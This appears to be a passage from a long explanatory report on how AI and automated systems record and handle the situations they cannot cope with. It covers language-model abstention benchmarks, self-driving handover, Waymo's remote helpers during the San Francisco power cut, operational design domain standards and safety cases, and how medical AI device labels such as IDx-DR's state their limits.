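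One remedy is to make the model state whether a question is answerable before it starts solving it, and stop if the answer is no. With this step, the model abstained on close to 100% of the questions it detected as unanswerable. The step can't help when the model doesn't detect that a question is unanswerable.

Some recent models do much better when the difficulty is a fact they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. In its autumn 2026 standings, of the questions Google's Gemini 4 Argon didn't get right, it answered only 4% wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest. This measure differs from selective risk, and a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0% on it. Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the best overall score at 54, has a rate of 11%. If the overall score is the percentage right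 minus the percentage wrong, Carbon gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, its selective risk is then about 7% at 63% coverage.

Rejecting a list of wrong answers seems to be harder. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on 194 multiple-choice questions from published Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. Every model received each question in two versions, one with the correct answer and one with another wrong answer in its place. Ideally, abstention would rise sharply when the correct answer was removed, but it rose by about 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically clear for only two of the eight models.

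When the correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Wilcox and colleagues count this as false abstention, which seems harsh when a model can't work out the answer. Their figures imply that Astra was right on about nine in ten of the questions it answered, and Terra on about half. Abstaining apparently improved Astra's accuracy, but it isn't enough by itself, since Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on nearly half the questions and was right on only about six in ten of the rest. When the correct answer was missing, Astra still chose a wrong one 26% of the time, and Terra did so over 98% of the time. These numbers are rough, because language models wrote and checked the questions and no expert reviewed them.

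This behaviour is hard to test on rare situations when the data doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) partly gets around this by asking models about made-up concepts. A model's behaviour on these concepts predicted its behaviour on rare real ones, so a developer can look for this weakness without first collecting rare examples.

### Handing over to a person

A car on a motorway can't wait for someone to review a difficult situation. In driver-assistance systems, the driver is supposed to be watching and may get no notice. At Level 3, where the driver may do other things, the car has to ask the driver to take over. In *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions*, from a European research project with most of the large carmakers, Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021) expect the driver to do so "given a sufficient lead time".

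Giving the driver enough warning is hard. If a driver needs ten seconds to put down a phone and understand the traffic, a car at 40 mph travels nearly 600 feet in that time. The car must either detect the end of its supported conditions that far ahead or keep driving in conditions it wasn't designed for until the driver is ready. The end of an approved stretch of road is on the map, so the car can warn the driver well in advance, but it may not detect a fog bank or unmarked roadwork until shortly before reaching it.

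The handover can fail even when the warning comes in time. The driver may be asleep, or may grab the wheel before working out what the car couldn't handle. A developer that relies on handover therefore needs a plan for drivers who don't respond.

### Stopping safely

That plan is the *minimal risk manoeuvre*, in which the car brings itself to the safest state it can reach. Engineers call that state the minimal risk condition, and it might be a stop on the hard shoulder, or in the lane if there is nowhere else to go. According to Cao and colleagues, the manoeuvre should begin when the automation can no longer drive or the driver ignores a request to take over. They say it could be very simple for a Level 3 car whose driver can always step in, but they still recommend having one because of product liability.

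The car has to perform this manoeuvre when it is already in difficulty, and Cao and colleagues warn that some of the information it normally uses will probably be missing. Fog that hides the road ahead from the cameras also hides the hard shoulder, and a car that can't find the shoulder may have to stop where it is. A stationary car in a live lane is the same hazard that the two Fords hit. In their checklist, Cao and colleagues ask developers to compare what the manoeuvre needs with what the sensors will still provide, and to test how surrounding drivers might react.

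### Asking a remote helper

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over. When its software has low confidence in how to proceed, the car can stop and send a request to a person in an office. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that these helpers at Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, give advice but don't drive the car. About half of them work in the Philippines.

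To get remote advice, the car has to detect its own uncertainty and have a working connection. The advice has to arrive while the car can still safely stand still, which may be minutes in a quiet street and almost no time in front of a fire station. Delays on the connection can therefore make this process fail. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven operators and found that they seem to set their own limits for how much delay is dangerous. The advice can also be bad. All seven operators said their cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but the office said that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on this.

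There can also be too few helpers. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That can be enough if the cars need help at different times. But if 700 cars request help at once and each request takes 30 seconds, each helper has ten requests to clear, and the last cars stand still for four and a half minutes before a helper responds.

### The San Francisco power outage

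On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote helper to check before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the state's utilities commission that the first hours went without notable problems. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, and the helpers fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

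Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakes stops for cars when it mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes ordinary traffic delays, so we can't tell from it how many stops the missing checks caused.

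City officials described a worse evening. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, reports that one stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Waymo's hotline for first responders was also overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

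The two accounts differ on some points. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had to move, while SFMTA counts at least four such incidents. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo in the way, well before requests surged. This suggests that the city's trouble began before 5 p.m., though one car doesn't prove that the system was already struggling. The trouble also continued after Waymo stopped taking passengers, with reports peaking between 6 and 8 p.m., because suspending the service did not clear the cars from the streets.

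Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right but incomplete. Each car did roughly what its designers intended, and for a single car at a dark junction, waiting for a person was cautious.

Chow's rule helps explain what went wrong, because it assumes the penalty for abstaining is the same however many other cases the system refuses. In San Francisco, every car that stopped to request help made the wait longer for the others, and a car blocking an ambulance does far more harm than one that delays a few drivers. The cars kept stopping to request help even as the harm from doing so rose sharply during the evening.

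Waymo's repairs fit this reading. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests to human helpers. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert. Cars will presumably cross some junctions without the check a person would previously have made. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that this is safe, although helpers may have approved some of them.

It is harder to say whether this gap was deliberate. Waymo introduced the checks early in its deployment and says they worked in smaller outages. It is unclear whether anyone at Waymo had calculated what would happen to hundreds of cars in a large one. SFMTA argues that big power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen and that companies should have to plan for them. Waymo also had some warning about its hotline. During an earlier emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without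 getting an effective response.

Since July 2026, a state law has required robotaxi companies to connect first responders who call their hotlines to a person within 30 seconds, but it doesn't address cars that get stuck. On July 4, dozens of Waymos were stranded in San Francisco traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The city's mayor then asked California for tougher rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies.

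### Carrying on

A system that carries on as normal doesn't need to detect anything, and it gives people no reason to step in. Developers sometimes choose this, as Ford did when it programmed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at high speed. More often, a system carries on because another behaviour has failed. The 32 rare cases that the detector misses in the invented example get ordinary-looking answers, and so does the dog owner who forgot to give a weight.

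If the system gives no warning, a person has to notice the problem unaided and in time to correct it. A driver may have a few seconds. A patient whose scan the software wrongly cleared may have months, but will probably learn of the mistake only when symptoms appear. Someone who asked a language model a question it should have declined may never find out that the answer was wrong, because it reads just like a correct one.

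## How driving systems' gaps are recorded in safety cases and owner's manuals

When a driving system keeps going without warning in a situation it wasn't designed to handle, the people in and around the car depend on what its maker analyzed and documented beforehand. For a car that drives itself, engineers describe the operational design domain (ODD) and then build a safety case around it. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Regulators see some of this material, but buyers of ordinary cars with driver assistance usually get only the owner's manual.

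### Writing an operational design domain

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), is the international standard for writing an ODD. It applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, where the driver may do other things or there is no driver. It calls each operating condition an attribute and sorts attributes into three groups. Scenery is whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are weather, light, airborne particles and the data connection. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the car itself.

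Each attribute branches into narrower ones. Weather includes rainfall, and rainfall includes light rain, defined as less than 2.5 mm an hour. Engineers can also link attributes. In one of the standard's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain. In another, the boundary is two minutes of heavy rain.

The manufacturer chooses where to put the boundary and how much detail to give, but using a general term commits it to every condition the taxonomy lists under that term. An engineer who writes only "rainfall" has included every kind of rain, and must specify "light rain" if the car can't handle anything heavier.

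ISO 34503 also separates the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions in the place where the car will work. The gaps are conditions in the target domain that the ODD leaves out, such as a town's steep cobbled streets. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a car may meet. The standard therefore calls for the car to compare its surroundings with the ODD as it drives, and to detect that it is nearing the boundary early enough to hand over, stop safely or continue in a reduced mode. It doesn't set requirements for how the car monitors these conditions, so a well-written ODD is no evidence that the car can detect when it has left the ODD.

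### When the list doesn't mention something

A *restrictive* definition of an operational design domain (ODD) includes only the conditions it lists, while a *permissive* one includes everything the developer has not excluded. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) describes both and presents software designed for restrictive definitions.

Suppose a self-driving delivery van comes to some roadworks where the crew has put up portable traffic lights. ISO 34503 counts traffic lights as regulatory signs, and lets the developer divide signs into full-time and temporary ones. Whether the van is still inside its ODD depends on the wording and on the convention:

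| What the developer wrote | Convention | Temporary lights are |
|---|---|---|
| Main roads, daylight, light rain | Restrictive | Outside |
| Main roads, daylight, light rain | Permissive | Inside |
| The same, plus "regulatory signs" | Restrictive | Inside, because the general term takes in its subtypes |
| The same, plus "full-time traffic lights" | Restrictive | Outside |
| Everything in a mapped zone | Either | Inside, unless the developer excluded them |

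The first two rows have identical wording, so a fleet operator who receives that list without the convention can't tell whether to keep the vans away from roadworks. The last row follows from a rule in ISO 34503 that naming a zone includes everything within it, which makes "the whole town centre" a much bigger promise than it may sound.

ASAM, an association of car makers and suppliers that writes data formats for the industry, worked through a less obvious case in its concept paper for a machine-readable ODD language. If the shared taxonomy has no entry for temporary lights, they fall outside the ODD under both conventions. If somebody later adds the entry, temporary lights stay outside a restrictive ODD but move inside a permissive one. With a permissive ODD, the developer has then promised that the van can handle temporary lights, although nobody has edited the ODD or tested the van.

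ASAM recommends the restrictive convention overall, partly for this reason. It quotes an earlier British project's argument that engineers are unlikely to have specifically designed a car for something they didn't foresee. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the idea to farm machinery, combines the two conventions. Unmentioned attributes are outside the domain, but mentioning an attribute includes all its subtypes. This is also the safest way to read ISO 34503.

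A restrictive list is safer, but it is bad at showing which gaps are deliberate. It leaves out temporary lights and volcanic ash whether or not the developer considered them. An explicit exclusion at least shows that somebody considered the situation. The best ODD for a reader would therefore be restrictive but also list the developer's known exclusions, even though they are logically redundant.

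The California table, for example, leaves out Mercedes' limit on heavy rain, so anyone who takes it as a complete list of exclusions will conclude that the car can drive itself in a downpour.

### Hazards that an ODD leaves out

Some gaps can't be expressed in an operational design domain (ODD), however carefully the developer writes it. An ODD describes conditions such as road type and weather. Ford's cruise control doesn't respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, and a stationary vehicle can appear on any road where the feature works.

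DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), from the French transport ministry, recommends keeping such hazards, and the system's responses to them, out of the ODD. If the ODD included them, a car might be highly automated for some hazards and only partly automated for others, and the driver would have to expect it to hand back control unpredictably. DGITM thinks it very ambitious to expect drivers to know the hazards in that much detail, let alone for every system they might use. It also says a list of the hazards a car can handle would reveal what its sensors can detect, which is probably the manufacturer's most sensitive commercial information.

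There are fair reasons for keeping the operational design domain (ODD) simple, but an ODD can then be accurate and complete by its own rules without mentioning the most dangerous thing the system doesn't do. The hazard analysis has to record that instead, and outsiders rarely see it.

### Known hazards under ISO 21448

The main standard for that analysis is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022), which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), was current but under review in 2026.

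The standard's central term is *functional insufficiency*, which means that either the specification is incomplete, as when it omits an uncommon road sign, or the technology is inadequate, as when a sensor's range is too short. ISO notes that developers may or may not know about an insufficiency at a given time. A *triggering condition* is whatever causes the insufficiency to take effect, such as a road sign that the emergency braking system misclassifies as a car.

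The standard starts from the observation that a system without faults can still behave dangerously, so Ford's reply that investigators had found no defects does little to show that its system is safe by that standard. ISO adds that drivers may expect different behaviour from what the developer intended.

Under the standard, a developer looks for hazardous scenarios, estimates the risk and compares it with a criterion for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the developer can improve the system, restrict the function, hand control to a person or act against foreseeable misuse. It then evaluates the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after these measures, separately for known and unknown scenarios. A developer that restricts the function creates a deliberate gap, which the standard allows.

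The withdrawn 2019 version of the standard suggests, for example, reducing lane-keeping assistance when the sensors can't clearly detect the lane, and continuing on radar with less control over the car when low sun blinds the camera (ISO, 2019). If a snowstorm blinds every sensor, the system asks the driver to take over. If the system can't detect that its sensors are failing, the developer can restrict the function only in the documentation, so the gap is at best disclosed.

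Under the 2019 text, a developer can also accept a triggering event without further work if the probability of a hazardous event is below the target and there is no "systematically unacceptable scenario". The text's example of such a scenario is a structure that makes a car's emergency system brake excessively every time. A fleet might pass the structure so rarely that the average risk looks tiny, but the risk is high for a driver who passes it daily. By this reasoning, a situation's rarity alone is a poor reason to accept a system that fails every time it arises.

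Under another, more lenient passage, a developer may release a system that has made one hazard worse if it has reduced others enough to compensate. Such a trade could reduce total harm but may shift some of it to different people. For example, a car that brakes less often for obstacles that aren't there puts the driver behind it at less risk, but puts a person in a broken-down car ahead at more risk.

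Owner's manuals have an odd role here. In ISO 21448, switching a system on outside the ODD given in the user manual is "direct misuse", whether or not the car could have prevented it. The developer can't dismiss it for that reason, because the standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Still, the manual decides which side of the line the driver is on. A driver who uses hands-free mode on an approved road, and whose manual never mentions stationary vehicles, is using the feature as intended when a stationary vehicle appears. (Failing to watch the road would be misuse of another kind, which ISO calls indirect.)

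### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600, whose third edition dates from March 2023, is an American standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision. It lets developers choose their technology. UL explains that they needn't fit a particular sensor or drive a fixed number of test miles, but they must argue credibly in the safety case that the car will detect and classify relevant objects within the limits of its operational design domain (ODD).

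A developer's safety case also has to address violations of the ODD, as part of how the product responds to abnormal conditions. For the delivery van, the developer has to argue either that it will never reach temporary lights or that it will recognise them as something it can't handle and stop safely. Arguing that the van drives well everywhere else wouldn't be enough.

The standard contains long lists of prompts that a design team should consider. Underwriters Laboratories describes these lists as non-exhaustive and expects teams to add their own items. Like the public catalogues of driving conditions, the lists make it harder for a developer to claim not to have known about anything on them.

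An independent assessor has to check the safety case. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's principal contributors, this assessor can come from inside the company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Such an audit will reveal a claim with no evidence behind it, but might not reveal a false premise.

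UL 4600 now has a counterpart in ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification with a clause describing the safety case for automated driving (ISO, 2025). *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats the two documents as complementary.

### How a gap disappears into an assumption

Here are two versions of a fragment from an invented safety case for the delivery vans. Both use the same van, town and test results.

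| Part | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The vans are acceptably safe on the town's main roads. | The vans are acceptably safe on the town's main roads. |
| Context | The ODD covers main roads, daylight, light rain and permanent traffic lights. It excludes temporary lights (the deliberate gap). | The ODD covers main roads in daylight and light rain. |
| Assumption | The council announces 95% of temporary lights in advance, and the operator routes the vans around those. | The vans will not meet temporary lights, because the operator routes them around roadworks (where the gap has gone). |
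| Evidence | Tests at permanent lights, tests of the route planner, the council's records, and tests at unannounced temporary lights. | Tests at permanent lights and tests of the route planner. |
| Residual risk | The vans will run about 30 red lights a year. | None identified. |

Suppose the town has 200 sets of temporary lights a year and the council fails to announce 5% of them, or 10. If the vans pass each of these 60 times before it comes down, they meet unannounced lights 600 times a year. In tests, the vans recognise such lights and stop 90% of the time, so they would drive on 60 times a year. The lights would be red on half of those occasions, which gives the 30 red lights.

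No developer could leave that figure in a safety case and release the vans. It would have to improve the detection, get better information from the council or keep the vans off the road. In version B nobody calculates the figure, because the assumption sets the number of encounters to zero. This could happen without anyone lying, since the route planner does steer around the roadworks in its data and it passed its tests.

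Assumptions in an argument are accepted without evidence, so a reader who checks that every claim has evidence can miss this one. The requirement in UL 4600 to deal with ODD violations may not help, because Version B doesn't exclude temporary lights, and under the permissive convention a van that meets some hasn't left its ODD. The assessor would have to ask what happens when the assumption is false. A developer can make that question unavoidable by turning the assumption into a claim, with evidence that it holds and a description of what the van does when it doesn't.

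Ford's cruise control depends on an attentive driver to brake for a stopped car, and Waymo's vehicles depended on remote helpers to answer quickly. Both assumptions hold most of the time.

### What developers publish and what they file

Developers of self-driving vehicles publish their methods more readily than their safety cases. In 2021 Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, released the framework of its safety case, a tree of claims supporting the main claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Waymo described its approach to safety cases in a 2023 paper. Outsiders can learn from these documents what kinds of argument the companies think they need to make. The companies do not publish the evidence, the residual risks or most of the assumptions, and a reader would have to examine those assumptions to find a hidden gap.

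UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It applies in countries that have adopted it, including those of the European Union but not the United States. DGITM quotes the regulation as requiring the system to be free from unreasonable risk within its design domain and "declared boundaries". The authority therefore judges the car against limits that the manufacturer declares. The manufacturer submits a formal package of documents for approval but may keep its confidential analysis on its own premises, where inspectors can read it but drivers cannot.

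A newer UN regulation is meant to cover automated driving in general, and its drafters aimed for adoption in June 2026. Countries have six months to object after adoption, so even on that timetable it would not take effect before about January 2027. The drafts include the ODD in their part on the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, records a proposal to change a sentence there because the ODD includes no definition of traffic behaviour. DGITM had raised the same difficulty, that other road users' behaviour matters greatly to safety but is hard to include in a description of the operating conditions.

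In California, a manufacturer that wants to deploy self-driving cars has to describe their operational design domain (ODD) to the DMV and identify common conditions, such as snow, fog or wet roads, in which the cars can't operate reliably. The DMV publishes a shorter version in its table. The state's 2025 draft rules rely on what the manufacturer discloses, so a vague ODD would give the regulator little to enforce.

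Some of this could become easier to check. In April 2025, ASAM released the first full version of OpenODD, a computer-readable format for specifying which conditions an ODD includes and excludes (ASAM, 2025). ASAM had planned for several uses, including one in which a road authority warns vehicles when their route is likely to exceed their ODD. A council could then tell the delivery vans about temporary lights directly. Developers would first have to share their ODDs with road authorities, and using OpenODD does not oblige them to do so.

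### How owner's manuals word the limits

Makers of driver-assistance systems don't usually publish a safety case, and the owner's manual is the main public record of what the system won't do. ISO (2019) lists the manual among its measures against foreseeable misuse, along with better displays and systems that monitor the driver. ISO 34503, though written mainly for higher levels of automation, calls the aim "informed safety", meaning that the user knows what the system can do and what its limits are.

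Most manuals contain general warnings, for instance that the driver is responsible at all times or that the system may not work in all conditions. These warnings may matter in court, but they are true of every driver-assistance system on sale, so a driver learns nothing from them about a particular system. A manufacturer could fix a gap or introduce a new one without having to change these warnings.

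A specific warning describes behavior that some other car doesn't share. In 2018, Volvo's manual for Pilot Assist, which steers and keeps a distance from the car ahead, covered the case where that car turns off and there is stationary traffic beyond it. Above about 20 mph, Pilot Assist will ignore the stationary vehicle and return to the speed the driver had set, so the driver must brake. The warning is alarming, but it contains nearly everything a driver needs. It describes a situation that is easy to see through the windscreen, what the car will do, and who has to act.

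Tesla's manual of the same period was specific about the situation but vaguer about the car's behaviour. It warned that the cruise control may not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph when the car ahead moves out of the way. "May not" is accurate if the sensors sometimes miss the vehicle, but it would be misleading for a system programmed to ignore stationary vehicles above a certain speed, because a driver could reasonably take it to mean that the car will usually brake. Even so, Tesla's manual gave drivers more information than Ford's, which left out the 65 mph rule.

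Readers can tell from the verbs in a warning whether a limit is a design rule or a matter of performance, if the manufacturer chooses them carefully. For a design rule, the manual can give the exact threshold and state that the system will not respond. A performance limit has no exact boundary, so the most useful thing a manufacturer could add is a rate, such as how often the car failed to brake in tests at each speed.

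A manual that covered every combination of speed, light and obstacle could contain hundreds of warnings, which would make the one about the stopped car hard to find among those about mud on the sensors. DGITM's doubt about how many hazards a driver can learn applies here too. Manufacturers have to choose which gaps to emphasize, and they can use the hazard analysis to decide. A gap deserves its own sentence near the front of the manual if it can kill someone and the car gives no warning, particularly when the driver has seen the system cope with something similar at lower speed.

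## How medical devices' gaps are recorded in labels

A company that wants to sell medical AI software in the United States usually has to send its proposed label to the FDA along with its evidence, and the FDA can ask for changes. US carmakers, by contrast, can print an owner's manual without a regulator reading it first. A device's label is all the written material that comes with it, including the manual. Labels have conventional headings, so readers can learn about a gap from the heading it appears under as well as from its wording.

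### Five places for the same gap

Suppose a company sells software that looks for broken bones in X-rays and doesn't support its use in children. It could record this in any of five places:

| Part of the label | Possible wording | What a doctor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Indications for use | For adults with a suspected fracture | Children are outside the supported group, for some reason |
| Contraindications | Do not use in children | The company knows of a hazard serious enough to rule out use |
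| Warnings | The software may mark a child's growth plates as fractures, so a radiologist must check each result | What goes wrong and what to do about it |
| Precautions | Safety and effectiveness in children have not been established | The company lacks the evidence |
| Limitations | Few of the training images came from children | A fact about the data, with consequences the doctor has to work out |

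A company that has never tested its software on children can limit the indications to adults or add a precaution, but it knows of no hazard to list in a contraindication or warning. The indications are the least informative place to record a gap, because a company would write "for adults" whether it had found a serious problem in children or had never tested for one.

A device's indications for use can also limit its task. Some software is allowed to move scans of suspected strokes up a radiologist's queue but not to diagnose strokes. The FDA repeated this distinction to hospitals in a 2022 letter.

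US doctors can legally use a device outside its indications, a practice called off-label use. The indications mainly restrict what the company may promote, so if they are the only part of the label that excludes children, a doctor can still use the software on a child.

### What European instructions must contain

Annex I of the European Union's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation requires a device's instructions for use to specify, as appropriate, its indications, contraindications, intended users and intended patient groups. The manufacturer must present any residual risk that users need to know about as a limitation, contraindication, precaution or warning. The instructions must also cover the measures users should take.

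*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the general US labelling rules for devices contain no instructions about age, although the rules for drugs do. The European rule at least makes manufacturers consider who their patients are, but it doesn't set a format, so a manufacturer can still write "adult patients" without giving an age.

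Some gaps lie outside the software. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (Van Kolfschooten, 2023) argues that the EU's rules address technical biases, such as unrepresentative data, but neglect the setting in which people use a device. An app could be truthfully labelled as analysing symptoms equally well at every age, but an older patient who can't use a smartphone would not benefit from it.

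### The FDA's draft guidance and its sample card

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that labels describe "all known limitations" of an AI device, including ones too mild for a warning. For example, if the training data included few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor would benefit from knowing this when the software suggests that diagnosis. The draft also recommends that labels describe the people in the test data, how well the device works for important subgroups, and which equipment it is compatible with. It suggests putting important information on the screen as well, so that users see it when they need it.

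The FDA doesn't appear to have published a final version of the guidance. It put one on its B-list for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, but it intends to publish B-list documents only "as resources permit", according to *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. Even a final version would be a recommendation, and companies could satisfy the underlying law in other ways.

The draft includes a completed model card for invented software that screens for "Disease X" using an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The indications cover patients over 22 whose ECG comes from a compatible machine. The validation study excluded patients with pacemakers, but the card mentions this only in a list of exclusion criteria, next to technical items such as ECGs of the wrong length.

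A doctor who reads only the indications would conclude that the software is suitable for a 70-year-old with a pacemaker. Even after finding the exclusion, the doctor couldn't tell what the software would do with that patient's ECG. The invented product has quality checks that reject unsuitable recordings, but it is unclear whether a pacemaker would trigger them. The card would be more useful if it moved the pacemaker exclusion into the indications or a warning and described what happens to the recording.

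The model card includes a caution that only 10% of participants were under 40, so the software's performance in that group may not be fully known. The under-40s still made up about 2,500 of the validation study's 25,000 patients, while only about 75 patients (0.3%) were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. If a fifth of those 75 had the disease, as in the study overall, the software's ability to detect it in this group was tested on about 15 cases. The card doesn't mention these patients, although the FDA's outline for model cards has an entry for poorly represented patients.

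### Public summaries and full instructions

The FDA publishes a summary for most of the devices it authorises. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The 510(k) summary explains why the FDA accepted the comparison. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device go through the De Novo process, and the De Novo summary sets out the evidence behind the FDA's decision.

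Because these summaries explain a regulatory decision rather than instruct the people using the device, they can leave out a contraindication that appears in the full instructions. Companies can also keep trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of them. In the 510(k) process, a company may file a statement promising to supply information on request instead of a public summary.

### The label of IDx-DR

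IDx-DR is software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. In April 2018 it became the first device authorised by the FDA to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or result, according to R&D World's *FDA Permits Marketing of Artificial Intelligence-Based Device* (2018), a reprint of the agency's announcement. A family doctor's staff can photograph a patient's eyes and get an answer without an eye specialist. There may be no one present who can recognise a wrong answer, so staff depend on the label to know whom to screen.

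The software is now called LumineticsCore. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* gives the manufacturer's current label text, and Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's 2018 summary. They describe the same exclusions quite differently:

| Patient or photograph | Manufacturer's label | FDA's 2018 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 18 to 21 | Outside the indications, which start at 22 | Indications cover "adults"; the study enrolled people aged 22 and over |
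| Pregnant patient | Contraindicated | Not mentioned |
| Patient with blurred vision or floaters | Contraindicated | Mentioned only indirectly, as labelling for patients without visual symptoms |
| Patient who has had laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery | Contraindicated | Not mentioned |
| Photograph from another camera | Warning not to submit it | Warning that the software is only for one Topcon camera |

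A researcher who read only the summary would miss some of the most important of these exclusions, although the summary refers readers to the labelling for the complete list.

The age limit is particularly easy to misread. For medical devices, the FDA counts patients as children until they turn 22, so its reviewers may have understood "adults" to mean 22 and over. A clinic would probably take the word to include a 19-year-old patient. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that the indications for a later version, which the FDA cleared in 2022, still gave the age limit only as "adults". The manufacturer's current wording removes the ambiguity.

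The label excludes pregnant patients without giving a reason. The FDA's announcement explains that retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy and that the software isn't intended to evaluate rapidly progressing disease. The software may well read a pregnant woman's photographs correctly, but a negative result comes with advice to screen again in 12 months, which could be far too late. Staff who know the reason are less likely to treat a negative result as reassuring.

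The label lists pregnancy as a gap because the software can't recognise it from a photograph of the retina, so staff have to ask about it, as well as about symptoms and earlier treatment. A patient who has floaters but doesn't mention them could still get a negative result.

Some of the contraindications concern the camera's light rather than the AI, and apply to patients who are hypersensitive to light or take medicines that make them so. The label also warns that the software will miss retinopathy in some cases. These misses are ordinary errors, which occur even when staff follow every instruction.

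The FDA requires labels for later software of the same type to warn about image quality and about using the software to look for other diseases, and to describe the patients in the clinical study. These requirements don't specifically include naming groups the company never tested, although more general labelling rules may require it to disclose known hazards.

### When IDx-DR can't grade a photograph

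IDx-DR has an enforced gap for poor photographs. It can return "insufficient quality" instead of a result, and it gives the operator feedback on how to take a better picture. Digital Diagnostics instructs users to retest the patient immediately or refer the patient to an eye care provider. Some patients need pupil-widening drops before the camera can get a good image. If the software can't give a result after the drops, the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as a cataract, and should see an eye care provider.

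This disclosure is unusually complete because it covers the situation, what the software does, how staff will recognise it and what they must do next. The instruction matters because an ungradable photograph doesn't mean that the eye is healthy. In the study behind the authorisation, 10 of the 38 patients with ungradable photographs (26%) had retinopathy serious enough that the software is meant to detect it, about the same share as among patients it could grade.

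The software gave a result for 198 patients with the disease and correctly flagged 173 of them, or 87%. Another 10 patients with the disease had ungradable photographs, for a total of 208. If the clinic follows the instruction to refer everyone with an ungradable photograph, 183 of the 208 reach an eye specialist, or 88%. If it sends those patients home, only 173 do, or 83%, which is below the study's 85% threshold for sensitivity. The percentages are approximate because the numbers are small and the summary elsewhere counts 33 patients without a usable result instead of 38, but ignoring the instruction still makes the screening noticeably worse.

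Retaking photographs also takes time. About 65% of patients in the study needed only one round, but nearly 24% needed at least three retries. The same share needed drops, perhaps because operators used them after earlier attempts failed. A busy clinic has some reason to give up early, and the label is only useful if the clinic then refers the patient.

### When a label doesn't mention age

The IDx-DR indications mentioned adults, but many other AI devices' indications give no age. Zapotoczny and colleagues examined 952 submissions for AI devices that the FDA had listed by November 2024. Of the 948 with an indications statement, 565 (59.6%) didn't mention age. Most of the rest used broad terms such as "adult patients" or "all ages", and only 22 gave both a lower and an upper numerical age limit.

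Device labels have no convention for whether an indication that gives no age limit covers children. Suppose a six-year-old who may have a collapsed lung arrives at an emergency department, and the hospital has software indicated "to help detect a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray". The doctor could take the missing age limit as permission, since nothing in the indication excludes children, or as exclusion, since the FDA expects evidence for the patients a device is meant for and the company may have tested only adults. An operational design domain (ODD), by contrast, can state whether conditions it doesn't list are allowed (permissive) or excluded (restrictive).

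When a label gives no age limit, hospitals that take this as permission may use software that nobody has checked works for children. But if they assume the software isn't meant for children, they will have very little software for them. Zapotoczny and colleagues found only 42 devices, or 4.4%, specifically labelled for patients under 18, and none of these were in ophthalmology. Some software without an age limit may work well for children, particularly if it only processes images and doesn't make diagnoses.

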